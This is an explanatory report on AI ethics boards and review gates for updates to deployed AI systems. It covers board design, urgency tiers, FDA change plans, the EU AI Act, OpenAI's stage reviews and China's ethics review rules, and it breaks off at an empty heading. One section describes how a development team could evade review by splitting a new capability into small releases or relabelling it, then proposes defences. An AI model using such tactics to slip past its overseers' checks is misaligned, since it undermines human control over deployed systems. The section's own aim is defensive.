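# Ethics boards as an oversight mechanism for AI systems: approval speed, urgency tiers and the risk of rubber-stamping

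## What an ethics board is and which changes to an AI system it could review

An ethics board is a group of people that reviews an organisation's plans or products to promote ethical behaviour by the organisation. Hospitals and universities have used such boards for decades to review research on people, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) began to set up their own in the 2010s. *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), an introduction by the law firm CMS, describes boards at Microsoft, Google's laboratory DeepMind and Lucid AI, a Texas company with about ten employees. A board can help because the people who build a product usually want to release it, and reviewers with less at stake may notice a harm that the builders overlooked or preferred not to raise.

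AI systems are harder to review this way than most products because developers keep changing them after release. Within a month, a company may replace the model behind a chat assistant, rewrite its instructions and loosen one of its filters. A board that reviews every change slowly delays fixes as well as harmful changes. If it approves every change within an hour, its members are probably not reading the applications.

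### How it differs from other overseers

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition specifies the board's purpose but not its powers, so it covers both a working group of employees and a separate legal entity. According to *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025), typical members are ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, data scientists and business leaders, sometimes with outside advisers. Members write principles, review projects, recommend changes to design or deployment, and investigate complaints.

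A board of directors governs the whole company. It sets priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. By law, British directors must promote the success of the company for its members and use independent judgement and reasonable care. Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026) advises them to keep the final say over AI, including a veto. An ethics board seldom has the final say, and its members owe shareholders no such duty unless they are also directors.

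An ethics board exists because a company chose to have one, whereas regulators get their power from the state and their rules bind a company whether or not it agrees. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI governance into industry, organisation and team levels. Regulators belong to the industry level, most ethics boards to the organisation level, and developers to the team level.

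An ethics board often has to decide what standard a company should meet, whereas auditors check what the company did against an existing standard. An internal safety team tests models and builds safeguards, and the board judges the results.

A recent American agreement shows how easily ethics boards can be confused with other oversight bodies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies later agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent committee of the board to meet by 31 January 2027. A company could set up the safety team, the auditor and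 the committee of directors and still have no ethics board.

### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier break the design of a board into five choices. They rely on examples and argument rather than measurement, so their claims about what reduces risk are informed expectations.

The first choice is what the board will be responsible for. It could advise the directors, oversee model releases and publications, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases matters most for a system already in use. Schuett and colleagues warn that if the board supports risk assessments, other teams may test less thoroughly because they expect it to catch what they miss.

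An ethics board can be external or internal to the company. An external board is a separate legal entity, and its contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions. It is more independent but waits longer for information, and few companies want to give up that much power. Employees on an internal board know how the company works and whom to ask, but they have careers to protect, and management can disband the board. A company can have both. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for responsible innovation, gives the example of the software maker SAP, which has an external advisory board and an internal committee.

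Setting up a board's membership involves deciding how many members it has, what expertise they need, how much they are paid and how much time they commit. Among the boards that Schuett and colleagues compared, the smallest had 8 members and the largest had 22. The smallest was the Google council that closed a week after its announcement, and the largest was Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. None of the external boards seemed to require full-time work. Part-time members can follow fewer cases, and less closely, which matters a good deal if the cases are technical.

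Rules for decision-making cover the majority needed, the quorum, and who may call a meeting and at what notice. If the quorum is too high, the board may be unable to adopt some decisions at all. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency that the company does not want to discuss. It matters more whether the board's decisions are binding, meaning that the organisation has committed itself to follow them, or only advice. Even when a contract makes decisions binding, a company that ignores one faces at worst a claim for breach. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board.

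The last choice is how much money, information and access to outside experts the board gets. The Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, while Axon, a maker of police equipment, paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. Information may matter more than money. A company can withhold a test result, send it late or bury it in a long document, and a board that depends on the company for all its facts may never find out.

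Schuett and colleagues conclude that an ethics board is an extra layer of defence, and that most boards support or duplicate work that others already do. Because a board takes time and other resources, it is worth having only if it catches harms that the earlier layers miss or makes the people responsible for those layers more careful.

### From advice to refusal

Boards differ most in what happens when they object. Their powers form a ladder with four rungs.

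- Advise. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leadership on the challenges of AI. Leaders can decline the advice and need not tell anyone outside.
- Require a public answer. The Oversight Board makes recommendations about Meta's policies as well as ruling on posts. These do not bind the company, but Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* commits it to a public response within 60 days. When the board recommended a separate standard for AI-generated content, Meta's answer of 8 May 2026 was "No Further Action". The board lost, but anyone can look up the refusal.
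- Delay. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can hold back a release until the company resolves safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) describes it. The example comes from a board of directors because ethics boards with this power are hard to find.
- Refuse. A research ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB), must approve research on people before it starts. If the committee says no, the study does not go ahead.

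The Oversight Board's binding power belongs near the top of this ladder, but it covers what Meta does with individual posts. The board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the board can uphold or overturn Meta's decision on a post, and that Meta must carry out the result. The board can't use this power to decide whether Meta may release a new model.

### The life of one change

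Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chat assistant, and customers complain that it refers too many harmless questions to a pharmacist. A product manager proposes editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, so that the assistant answers more questions about doses itself. An engineer drafts the new wording. Testers compare how the old and new versions answer a fixed set of past questions, and a manager approves the edit. The engineer releases it to 1% of customers, then to everyone if error reports don't rise. Staff watch the logs and restore the old prompt if the assistant recommends a dangerous dose.

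These steps make up the update pipeline, the process by which developers build, test, approve, release and monitor a change to a deployed system. A gate is a point in the pipeline that a change cannot pass without a recorded decision. An ethics board could review the proposal and decide whether the assistant should discuss doses at all. It could also review the change after testing, or before the release expands from one per cent of customers to all of them. An early gate saves wasted work but gives the board little evidence to judge by. A gate before the full release gives it evidence from actual use, but only after some customers have been exposed to the risk.

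The edited prompt is one of six common kinds of change.

| Change | What the developer does | Why a board might want to see it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Replaces the underlying model with another | Behaviour can shift on every task at once, and old test results no longer apply |
| Retraining | Trains the current model further on new data or feedback | The model can pick up habits that nobody intended, while the product keeps its name |
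| Edited system prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions | The edit takes minutes and can alter the answers that every user gets |
| New tool access | Lets the system search the web, run code, send messages or make payments | A wrong answer can become a wrong action |
| Altered safety filter | Tightens or loosens the check that blocks certain requests or answers | A loose filter lets harm through; a tight one can turn away people who need help |
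| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | It is usually a repair, but the earlier version's faults come back with it |

The effort a change takes is a poor guide to its risk. A developer might spend months on a new model that behaves much like the old one, then cause serious harm by changing a single sentence in the prompt.

### Why a monthly meeting falls behind

Monthly meetings would be more frequent than those of the boards that Schuett and colleagues describe. Google's council planned four meetings a year, and Axon's board held two a year, with informal contact in between. If a developer made ten changes a week, a board that met monthly would have about 43 changes to review at each meeting. In a two-hour meeting, it would have less than three minutes for each.

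The board could ask to see only the five most serious changes, but then somebody else has to choose the five, and that person's judgement becomes the main check on the other 38. Approvals also become outdated. If members approve a filter in March based on tests with that month's model, and the developer retrains the model in April, they know less about how well the filter works than they think.

Boards of directors face a similar constraint. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) notes that they meet periodically, serve part-time and rely heavily on what management shows them. But they deal mainly with strategy, which does not change ten times a week. For ethics boards, CMS warned in 2018 that approval steps in a release pipeline "will increase the time to market".

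Schuett and colleagues suggest a permanent deployment committee within the board, which could decide faster because fewer people would take part. The Oversight Board already uses panels of five members for its standard cases. Its bylaws of June 2025 require eight weeks' notice for a full meeting in person but only two days for a remote one, and they waive the two days' notice in an imminent emergency.

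### Two errors, and the terms for measuring them

A board can err by approving a harmful change, or by delaying or refusing a good one. In the pharmacy example, the first error lets through a prompt that leads the assistant to recommend dangerous doses. The second leaves that prompt in place for another three weeks while the correction waits for a meeting.

A board's mistake is easier to overlook when it delays a useful fix than when it approves a harmful change. The harmful change may be reported in the newspapers, whereas people hurt during a delay may never learn that a fix was ready. Members who worry about their reputations therefore have some reason to hesitate, while those who owe their seats to the company have a reason to hurry. It is not obvious which pressure is stronger, and the answer probably differs from board to board.

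Two rates describe how well a board sorts its applications. The catch rate is the share of harmful applications that it refuses or has corrected, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless applications that it refuses. Delay is measured separately by approval latency, the time from a complete application to a decision.

In its bylaws, the Oversight Board (2025) aims to decide standard cases within 90 days of publishing their selection. Selection can itself take up to 90 days, so a user who appeals could wait about six months even if the board meets both of its normal limits.

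An urgency tier is a class of applications with its own reviewers, deadline and follow-up. Applications are assigned to a tier by how harmful a delay would be. In the Oversight Board's expedited review, for example, a panel votes without the full board, and the review must finish within 30 days. Meta may make an interim decision as long as it accepts the final one. This makes a slow review easier to tolerate, though the company acts on its own judgement during those 30 days.

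Rubber-stamping means approving applications without scrutiny that could have changed the decision. A board can scrutinize every application and still approve them all because applicants prepare well. A board that signs every application on arrival decides almost instantly and never wrongly refuses one, but it also catches none of the applications it should refuse. A company that tracks only speed and complaints would miss this failure and rate the board highly.

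### Why other review bodies come into it

Direct evidence on AI ethics boards is scarce. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues called the topic "understudied" and found a consultancy's white paper, some work on the purpose and practical problems of such boards, and a few case studies. There are also few bodies to study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that only three had a board-level risk committee. Only Anthropic had a clear additional oversight body outside its board of directors, and ten of the twelve scored zero on that criterion. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what their committees do.

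*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares case studies of four organisations. All four had governance frameworks and ethics initiatives, but under competitive pressure the effect of ethical oversight was "notably limited", whatever the organisation's structure. Four cases cannot establish how common this is, but they give a reason to distrust descriptions of a board that are based on its charter.

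Measuring latency and catch rates requires dated applications, recorded decisions, and some way to tell which applications should have been refused. Older review bodies have left far more of this material. Research ethics committees are the closest match in purpose, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI board could act as an IRB with a wider concern for safety and ethics. But a study plan changes much less often than a chat assistant, so the change advisory board is a better comparison for pace. This is a group outside the delivery team that approves changes to live software, although its members worry mostly about outages. Drug regulators face both errors in their starkest form, since patients can die from a bad medicine or while waiting for a good one. They also have the force of law behind them, unlike any company's ethics board.

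## How review is built into the update process: which changes need approval

An approval becomes outdated as the system changes, so an organisation needs a rule for when to seek a new one. It can require approval for every new version, though a board that meets monthly would soon fall behind. It can ask the board to approve a range of future versions in advance and specify the tests each must pass. It can also set a threshold and submit only the changes that exceed it for review. Written rules often combine these approaches, so whoever decides that a change is minor has a lot of influence over what the board reviews.

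Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that a system that is never updated fits its surroundings less and less well as they change. Updating creates a different problem, which they call update opacity, where expert users cannot tell why the new version gives a different answer to the same input. A doctor who has worked with a diagnostic program for a year has learned when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading. But if the developer announced every update, doctors would soon stop reading the announcements. An organisation therefore has to decide which changes need approval and, separately, which ones users should hear about.

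### The FDA's pre-approved change plans

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices manufacturers may sell, including software that reads scans or predicts disease. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to apply again. This process works better for devices such as hip implants than for software that manufacturers want to retrain every few months. In April 2019, FDA proposed letting manufacturers of AI devices seek approval for future changes in advance. A December 2022 law confirmed that changes made under an authorised plan need no new application. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced an edition with the same title issued eight months earlier (FDA, 2024).

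A predetermined change control plan is FDA's version of a pre-approved change plan. It lists the later changes that need no new approval and the tests they must pass, and a reviewer approves it once. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device application, and can do so on all three routes to market: premarket approval (for the riskiest devices), 510(k) clearance (for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale) and De Novo classification (for new types of device with low or moderate risk). The plan can cover changes that staff make by hand and changes that software makes automatically, as in a system that keeps learning from new data.

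Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans, and it expects to retrain the software for two more types of scanner. Its plan begins with a description of modifications, which states what the company will change, why, and how the software should perform afterwards. "Retrain the model on scans from these two scanners, for the same patients as before" might be acceptable, but "improve the model" would be too vague. In a separate draft, FDA has proposed such plans for medical devices generally. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a plan under that draft should contain "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can test, not every change it may one day want to make.

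The modification protocol comes next and sets out how the company will build, test and release each change. The company has to set the pass mark before it sees any results. For example, it might promise that the retrained software will find at least 95% of bleeds and raise no more false alarms than the old version. FDA recommends testing on data that was not used in training, generally from several sites that did not supply the training data. If the plan covers several changes, the company should include a table that links each one to its tests, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2024). Reviewers can then see at once whether any change lacks a test. The protocol also covers how the company will inform and train users and monitor the device after the update.

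The last part is the impact assessment, in which the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. For example, retraining on the new scanners might make the software worse on the old ones, so the company could promise to repeat the original tests as well.

When the company later retrains the software, it runs the tests in the protocol. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the company has to keep the old version, try again or submit a new application.

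Allowing a company to retest after a failure makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. Suppose each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests ten of them, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A sound protocol therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each.

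A change that would not have needed an application anyway, such as a clearer menu, is too small for the plan, and the manufacturer documents it in its own records. For devices with premarket approval, the manufacturer also includes the change in periodic reports to FDA. A significant change that the plan does not cover needs a new application. The 2025 guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

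The FDA Group, a consultancy, says plans are poorly suited to adding new patient groups, making changes that may need new clinical data, and fixing safety problems or recalls. If the company wanted its software to read children's scans, it would probably have to apply again. Leaving out safety fixes makes sense because nobody can specify a repair before discovering the fault, but it means these plans speed up improvements more than repairs.

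FDA also limits how much devices can differ from what it has examined. A competitor seeking 510(k) clearance must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the competitor must compare its device with the version FDA authorised before those changes. Without this rule, changes that FDA had never tested against its usual standard could accumulate from one device to the next.

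The 2022 law is binding, unlike the guidance. It also lets FDA require a plan to include labelling for safe use, performance requirements, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

It is hard to tell how well the scheme works in practice. FDA's page for the guidance gives no count of devices authorised with a plan. According to the 2024 edition, most of the applications with plans that FDA had reviewed were for devices using machine learning. That shows manufacturers were using the option by then, but not how often or how many of their updates failed the tests.

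### The EU's test of substantial modification

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, meaning one whose intended purpose affects people's safety or rights. The assessment is a documented check that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Providers must assess the system again after a "substantial modification". According to Ferrario and Hatherley, a change is substantial if the original assessment did not cover it in advance and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

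If the provider of software that ranks job applicants described monthly retraining in its original assessment, retraining the software as described is not a substantial change. Adding a data source that the assessment did not mention is substantial if it makes the software too inaccurate to meet the requirements. Starting to sell the software as a tool for choosing which employees to dismiss is also a substantial change, because the purpose is different. A new colour scheme would normally not be substantial, even if the assessment did not mention it, because it would affect neither compliance nor purpose.

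The exemption for foreseen changes resembles FDA's plan, but FDA has to authorise the plan before a manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including recruitment software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They decide how broadly to describe future changes and, later, whether a change fits that description. A regulator may disagree, but probably only after the change has taken effect. The Act also has no shorter form of approval for small changes, whereas China's ethics review rules have a simplified track for them.

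Ferrario and Hatherley object that the test is too coarse to deal with update opacity. A provider can retrain a model, redesign its interface or alter its accuracy for one group of patients without crossing the legal threshold, yet users may still need to change how much they rely on it. They propose tracking a profile of properties that affect whether the system is trustworthy, and setting two kinds of threshold. One would determine which changes the provider must escalate, and the other would determine which tolerable changes users should still be told about. They illustrate the proposal with a medical example, but it would still need testing in a working hospital.

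The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Until then, companies will have little enforcement practice from which to learn how regulators interpret "substantial".

### OpenAI's stage reviews

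OpenAI requires a safety review before a model can move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. For internal use, it tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protections against large-scale misuse and misbehaviour.

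Two OpenAI bodies are involved in these reviews. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, oversees those decisions and potentially has much more power than the advisory group.

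The November text requires the safety review, but the review's determinations only "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by the foundation's committee. This wording leaves unclear who chooses which determinations the group sees, and whether the group can insist on seeing one. "May be" could also apply to the committee's oversight, in which case neither body would have to look at a given release. OpenAI may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders can't hold the company to them.

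OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses similar wording, saying that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including after deployment. This could mean only that assessments happen at various times, or it could leave OpenAI free not to assess a change to a released model. The stage reviews alone would not cover a new tool or an edited system prompt, because neither moves a model from one stage to the next.

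The 2025 framework has firmer triggers, but they depend on what a model can do. If a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deployment. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI set these levels to address severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a chatbot that gave some patients bad advice would fall far below that, and OpenAI leaves such harms to other parts of its safety work.

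These triggers may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the critical level for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) interprets the committee's powers generously. It quotes the committee's task of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" and concludes that the committee can in effect approve or halt releases. OpenAI has also said that the committee can hold back a release. But the committee can have this power without being required to examine a release. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements, and on paper the committee still depends on somebody bringing it the right cases in time.

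A review between research and internal use can also come too late, because a capable model may cause harm while OpenAI is still training it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still writing the rules, which would add a gate inside the research stage if adopted.

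### A new tool for a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments and how to prepare for procedures. The product team wants to give it a tool that can move or cancel appointments. Booking software is generally not a medical device under American law, so the FDA would not review the change. The hospital relies instead on its own ethics board, which has already approved a change plan for the chatbot.

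Someone first has to classify the change. Under the plan, four proposals might come out as follows.

| Proposed change | Does the plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the hospital's updated leaflets | Yes, if the new version passes the standard test | The task and the users stay the same |
| Look up clinic opening hours | Yes, if the new version passes the standard test | The chatbot can read the information but cannot alter it |
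| Move or cancel appointments | No | A mistake could cost a patient treatment |
| Answer parents' questions about children | No | The board has seen test results only for adults |

The booking tool needs the board's approval, so the team prepares an evidence file, for which FDA's three headings work well. The description lists the records the tool can open and those it can alter. Under the protocol, staff replay 2,000 past requests in a copy of the booking system, with the pass criteria set beforehand. The tool must never cancel the wrong appointment, and it must hand the conversation to a person if a patient mentions new symptoms. The impact assessment weighs shorter telephone queues against the risk that a patient loses an urgent appointment through a misunderstanding.

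If the tool makes no wrong cancellations in the 2,000 tests, the board can be fairly confident only that its true error rate is below about 0.15%. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^2000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%. If patients make 300 such requests a day, a rate of 0.15% would still mean about three wrong cancellations a week. The replayed requests may also be easier than the ones patients will make once they know the chatbot can cancel things.

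The board approves the tool on three conditions. The chatbot must repeat the details and ask the patient to confirm, it may not handle urgent or cancer appointments, and staff must receive a daily list of every appointment it has cancelled. The board records these conditions and its reasons so that a later reviewer can tell what it knew and what worried it.

For the first four weeks, only the physiotherapy and hearing clinics use the tool, because a lost appointment there is less likely to do serious harm. The team tells the receptionists about the change before it takes effect, because they are used to a chatbot that cannot cancel appointments and would otherwise look elsewhere for the cause of a missing one.

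Patients may not know that the chatbot has cancelled their appointment until the day arrives, so staff can't rely on complaints to find mistakes. Instead, they phone a random sample of patients whose appointments it cancelled. If the chatbot cancels the wrong patient's appointment even once, the clinic manager switches it off without waiting for the board.

After four weeks, the board compares the results with the pass marks and decides whether to extend the tool to other clinics. The approval lapses if the hospital replaces the underlying model, because the team tested the tool with the old one.

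### How a team could avoid review

An approval threshold gives teams a reason to keep their changes below it. A team that has promised a feature by Friday can easily persuade itself that the change is minor, without meaning to deceive anyone. The remedies below are inferred from how thresholds work, and their effect in AI companies still needs to be measured.

The hospital's team could introduce the same booking tool in four steps. The team first lets the chatbot view appointments, which the plan allows because the chatbot alters nothing. It then has the chatbot draft cancellations for a receptionist to approve, and describes this as a time-saver for staff. In the next release, the system approves a draft automatically if no receptionist responds within an hour. Finally, the team cuts the hour to zero. Each release differs only slightly from the one before, but the chatbot can now cancel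 appointments by itself, and the board has never discussed giving it that ability.

Cumulative counting prevents this. The team has to compare each release with the last version the board reviewed, and the final version plainly differs from that one. FDA's rule for 510(k) comparisons also uses a fixed starting point. Cumulative counting works for numerical thresholds too. Suppose the board wants to see any retraining that changes more than 5% of the chatbot's answers on a fixed set of questions. Six rounds that each change a random 4% would all escape review if judged separately, although together they would alter about 22% of the answers. With cumulative counting, the second round would probably trigger a review. The drawback is that harmless small fixes also eventually add up to a review, but this is reasonable because the board's earlier tests are outdated by then.

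A team can also relabel a change to avoid review. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025), designed for small companies that make medical AI, describes a process that could allow this. At a planning meeting, the development team discusses whether a piece of work could affect patients, clinicians or other outsiders. If not, the work proceeds without further ethical scrutiny. If so, the team sets measures of acceptable performance, fairness and transparency, and checks them again after any change to the model, however simple the change seems. The first question saves small companies a lot of paperwork, but the people who answer it also have to meet the deadline, which gives them a reason to answer no. The hospital's team could avoid further scrutiny by calling its booking tool an internal scheduling aid, since the calendar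 belongs to staff.

The pilot that Nemteanu and colleagues planned would not detect relabelling. They intended to record the hours each phase takes, the fairness measures each project defines, and staff opinions. A team that wrongly classed its riskiest work as internal might still score well on hours.

The remedy is to have someone outside the team classify changes, preferably someone under a different manager. They still depend on the team for information, so the classification should rest on facts that are hard to obscure by rewording. "Can the system now alter a record that it could only read before?" is a better question than "Is this a major change?" because an engineer can answer it by checking the system's permissions. A team could also write its change plan so broadly that it covers nearly every change. The FDA's preference for a few specific, testable changes guards against this,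 provided the board rejects vague plans.

An outside classifier cannot assess a change that nobody submits, so the board needs random audits of the full release log, including changes that the team classed as exempt. If an auditor checks 10% of releases, a single mislabelled change has a 10% chance of being found, and a team that mislabels ten changes has about a 65% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9^10). Random audits are therefore more likely to catch repeated mislabelling than a single serious case, and patients may already have lost appointments before the audit, so the auditor should check every release that gives the system new permissions and sample only the rest.

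## Urgency tiers: the written rules for ordinary, simplified and emergency review

Someone has to decide how quickly and thoroughly the board will review each change. With only one procedure, a board would spend as long on correcting a clinic address as on fixing dangerous advice about doses. Many review systems therefore have several tracks, usually a full meeting for ordinary cases, a smaller group for minor ones and a short deadline for emergencies. China's rules for AI ethics review set out all three in unusual detail.

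### China's Measures for AI

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other Chinese agencies adopted trial Measures for the ethics review of AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The agencies published them on 3 April, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation. The AI Measures took effect on publication. Where they have no rule, the general 2023 Measures for science and technology apply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the 2023 Measures in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

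Organisations whose AI work involves sensitive ethical questions must have an ethics committee of at least seven members, including specialists in AI, ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. A company that cannot staff one can pay a service centre to do the review, but lawyers quoted by Law.asia still expect the rules to expose startups to compliance risks. A company that starts work without the required approval can face legal penalties.

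The AI Measures cover research, development and "other activities" that may create ethical risks, but have no separate procedure for updates to a product already on sale. A change to a released system comes before the committee either as a modification of an approved plan or because the person in charge reports that the risks have changed. Chongqing's local guide to the 2023 rules is broader and lists supplying and using AI among the activities that need review (重庆市科学技术局, *关于印发《重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引》的通知*, 2024).

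An applicant submits a technical plan, an assessment of the ethical risks and a plan for controlling them. If papers are missing, the committee has to name all of them at once, so it can't keep sending the applicant back for more. When the committee accepts the application, it chooses the review track based on how likely and how serious the risks are and whether there is an emergency.

On the ordinary track, at least five members must meet. They consider human well-being, fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and whether people can control the system. Under the 2023 Measures, two-thirds of the members present must agree to a decision. If five attend, four must agree, because three would be only 60%. Read literally, the rule applies to refusals as well as approvals, so a vote of three to two would produce no decision.

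The committee has 30 calendar days from the day it accepts the application. It can extend this period for a complex case or while it waits for more material, if it states the length of the extension. The AI Measures set no maximum for the extension and no deadline for accepting an application, so a committee could follow the rules and still take much longer than 30 days after receiving a complete file.

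It is less clear what a committee can do with a flawed application. In Geopolitechs' translation, the committee can approve it once it is modified. The ministry's official commentary, 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), instead mentions a second review after modification, and the 2023 Measures allow both. A second review could make applicants wait another month.

An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee must decide again within seven working days. The 2023 Measures had no time limits for appeals. In both versions the appeal goes to the committee that made the decision.

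### Simplified review and expert re-examination

Two members can decide a case on the simplified track, which is open to activities no riskier than daily life, minor modifications of an approved plan, and follow-up reviews where nothing major has changed. Minor modifications matter most for a developer that updates its system every week. The 2023 Measures allowed them on this track only if they did not affect the balance of risk and benefit, which would seem to exclude a small fix that made a system safer. The AI Measures, as Geopolitechs translates them, exclude only modifications that increase the risk relative to the benefit.

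If either reviewer has a negative opinion or a doubt, or if the two disagree, the case goes to a full meeting. The two reviewers can approve an application, but only a full meeting can refuse it. This protects applicants from a single stubborn reviewer and lets one worried reviewer bring in the whole committee. But a reviewer with a small doubt may decide not to mention it, knowing that it would require a meeting of at least five people.

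The simplified track has no shorter deadline. The 30-day limit appears in a part of the AI Measures that covers both tracks, so any time saved comes from not having to arrange a meeting.

Three kinds of system need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can sway public opinion or mobilise people;
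- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

After the committee passes such a system, a provincial authority or a central ministry convenes at least five experts, none of them from that committee. They have 30 days to respond, and two-thirds of them must agree. The committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion, with no stated deadline. An implant that adjusts a patient's mood could therefore wait 30 days for the committee, 30 more for the experts, and an unspecified time for the final decision.

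Many systems may avoid this expert review, because an activity is exempt if another procedure, such as the registration of generative AI services, already makes compliance with ethical requirements a condition. The ministry's commentary describes the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption relies heavily on the registration process, whose officials may care more about content than about risks such as emotional dependence.

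Committees can suspend or end approved activities and must review them at least every 12 months, or every six months if they are on the experts' list. A developer that makes ten changes a week would make about 260 in six months. The duty to report a change in risk therefore matters more than the scheduled review, but it works only if the person in charge recognises the change and is willing to report it.

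### Emergency review, and how the rules work in practice

An emergency review should "generally" finish within 72 hours. If the system also needs expert re-examination, the committee should generally finish its own part within 36 hours. Under the 2023 Measures, the 72 hours include the experts' time, which would leave the experts 36 hours. The AI Measures do not repeat that rule.

The 2023 Measures also require specialists in the relevant field to take part, as members or advisers, and forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards. A committee can hardly examine an application as thoroughly in three days as in thirty, so the ban is easier to obey if "standards" means the criteria for approval, which can stay the same even when the committee has less evidence.

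The AI Measures link urgency to circumstances "such as public emergencies". CSET translates the equivalent words in the 2023 Measures as "sudden public security incidents", but the Chinese term also covers epidemics, natural disasters and industrial accidents. A company that discovers its chatbot is giving dangerous advice has an urgent problem, though probably not a public emergency. The words "such as" would still allow the committee to use the fast track, but the company could not count on it.

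There is little evidence so far on how the rules work. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes a six-month pilot from 1 June in provinces with national pilot zones for AI. The tasks in Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) include setting up committees, carrying out reviews and turning the experience into technical standards. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* also lists a database of risk cases. On 26 August the ministry announced that it was organising reviews in several cities, but the *Beijing News* report, 姜's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), does not give the number of cases or the decision times.

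*凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026) quotes the Chinese economist Jiang Xiaojuan, who said at a conference in November that ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete measures. Two reviewers on the simplified track would face this problem whenever they judged whether a risk was no greater than those of daily life. In *AI与伦理* (张, 2026), the medical ethicist Liu Junrong says that review committees vary widely in ability, and that institutions accepting each other's decisions must not lead to nobody reviewing at all. The AI Measures let partners in a joint project rely on each other's reviews, so they could send the application to the least demanding committee.

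Better evidence may come in 2027. Committees must report on their year's work to a national platform by 31 March, which should give the government its first full set of records under the AI Measures. Neither set of Measures requires the government to publish these records.

### How other bodies handle urgent cases

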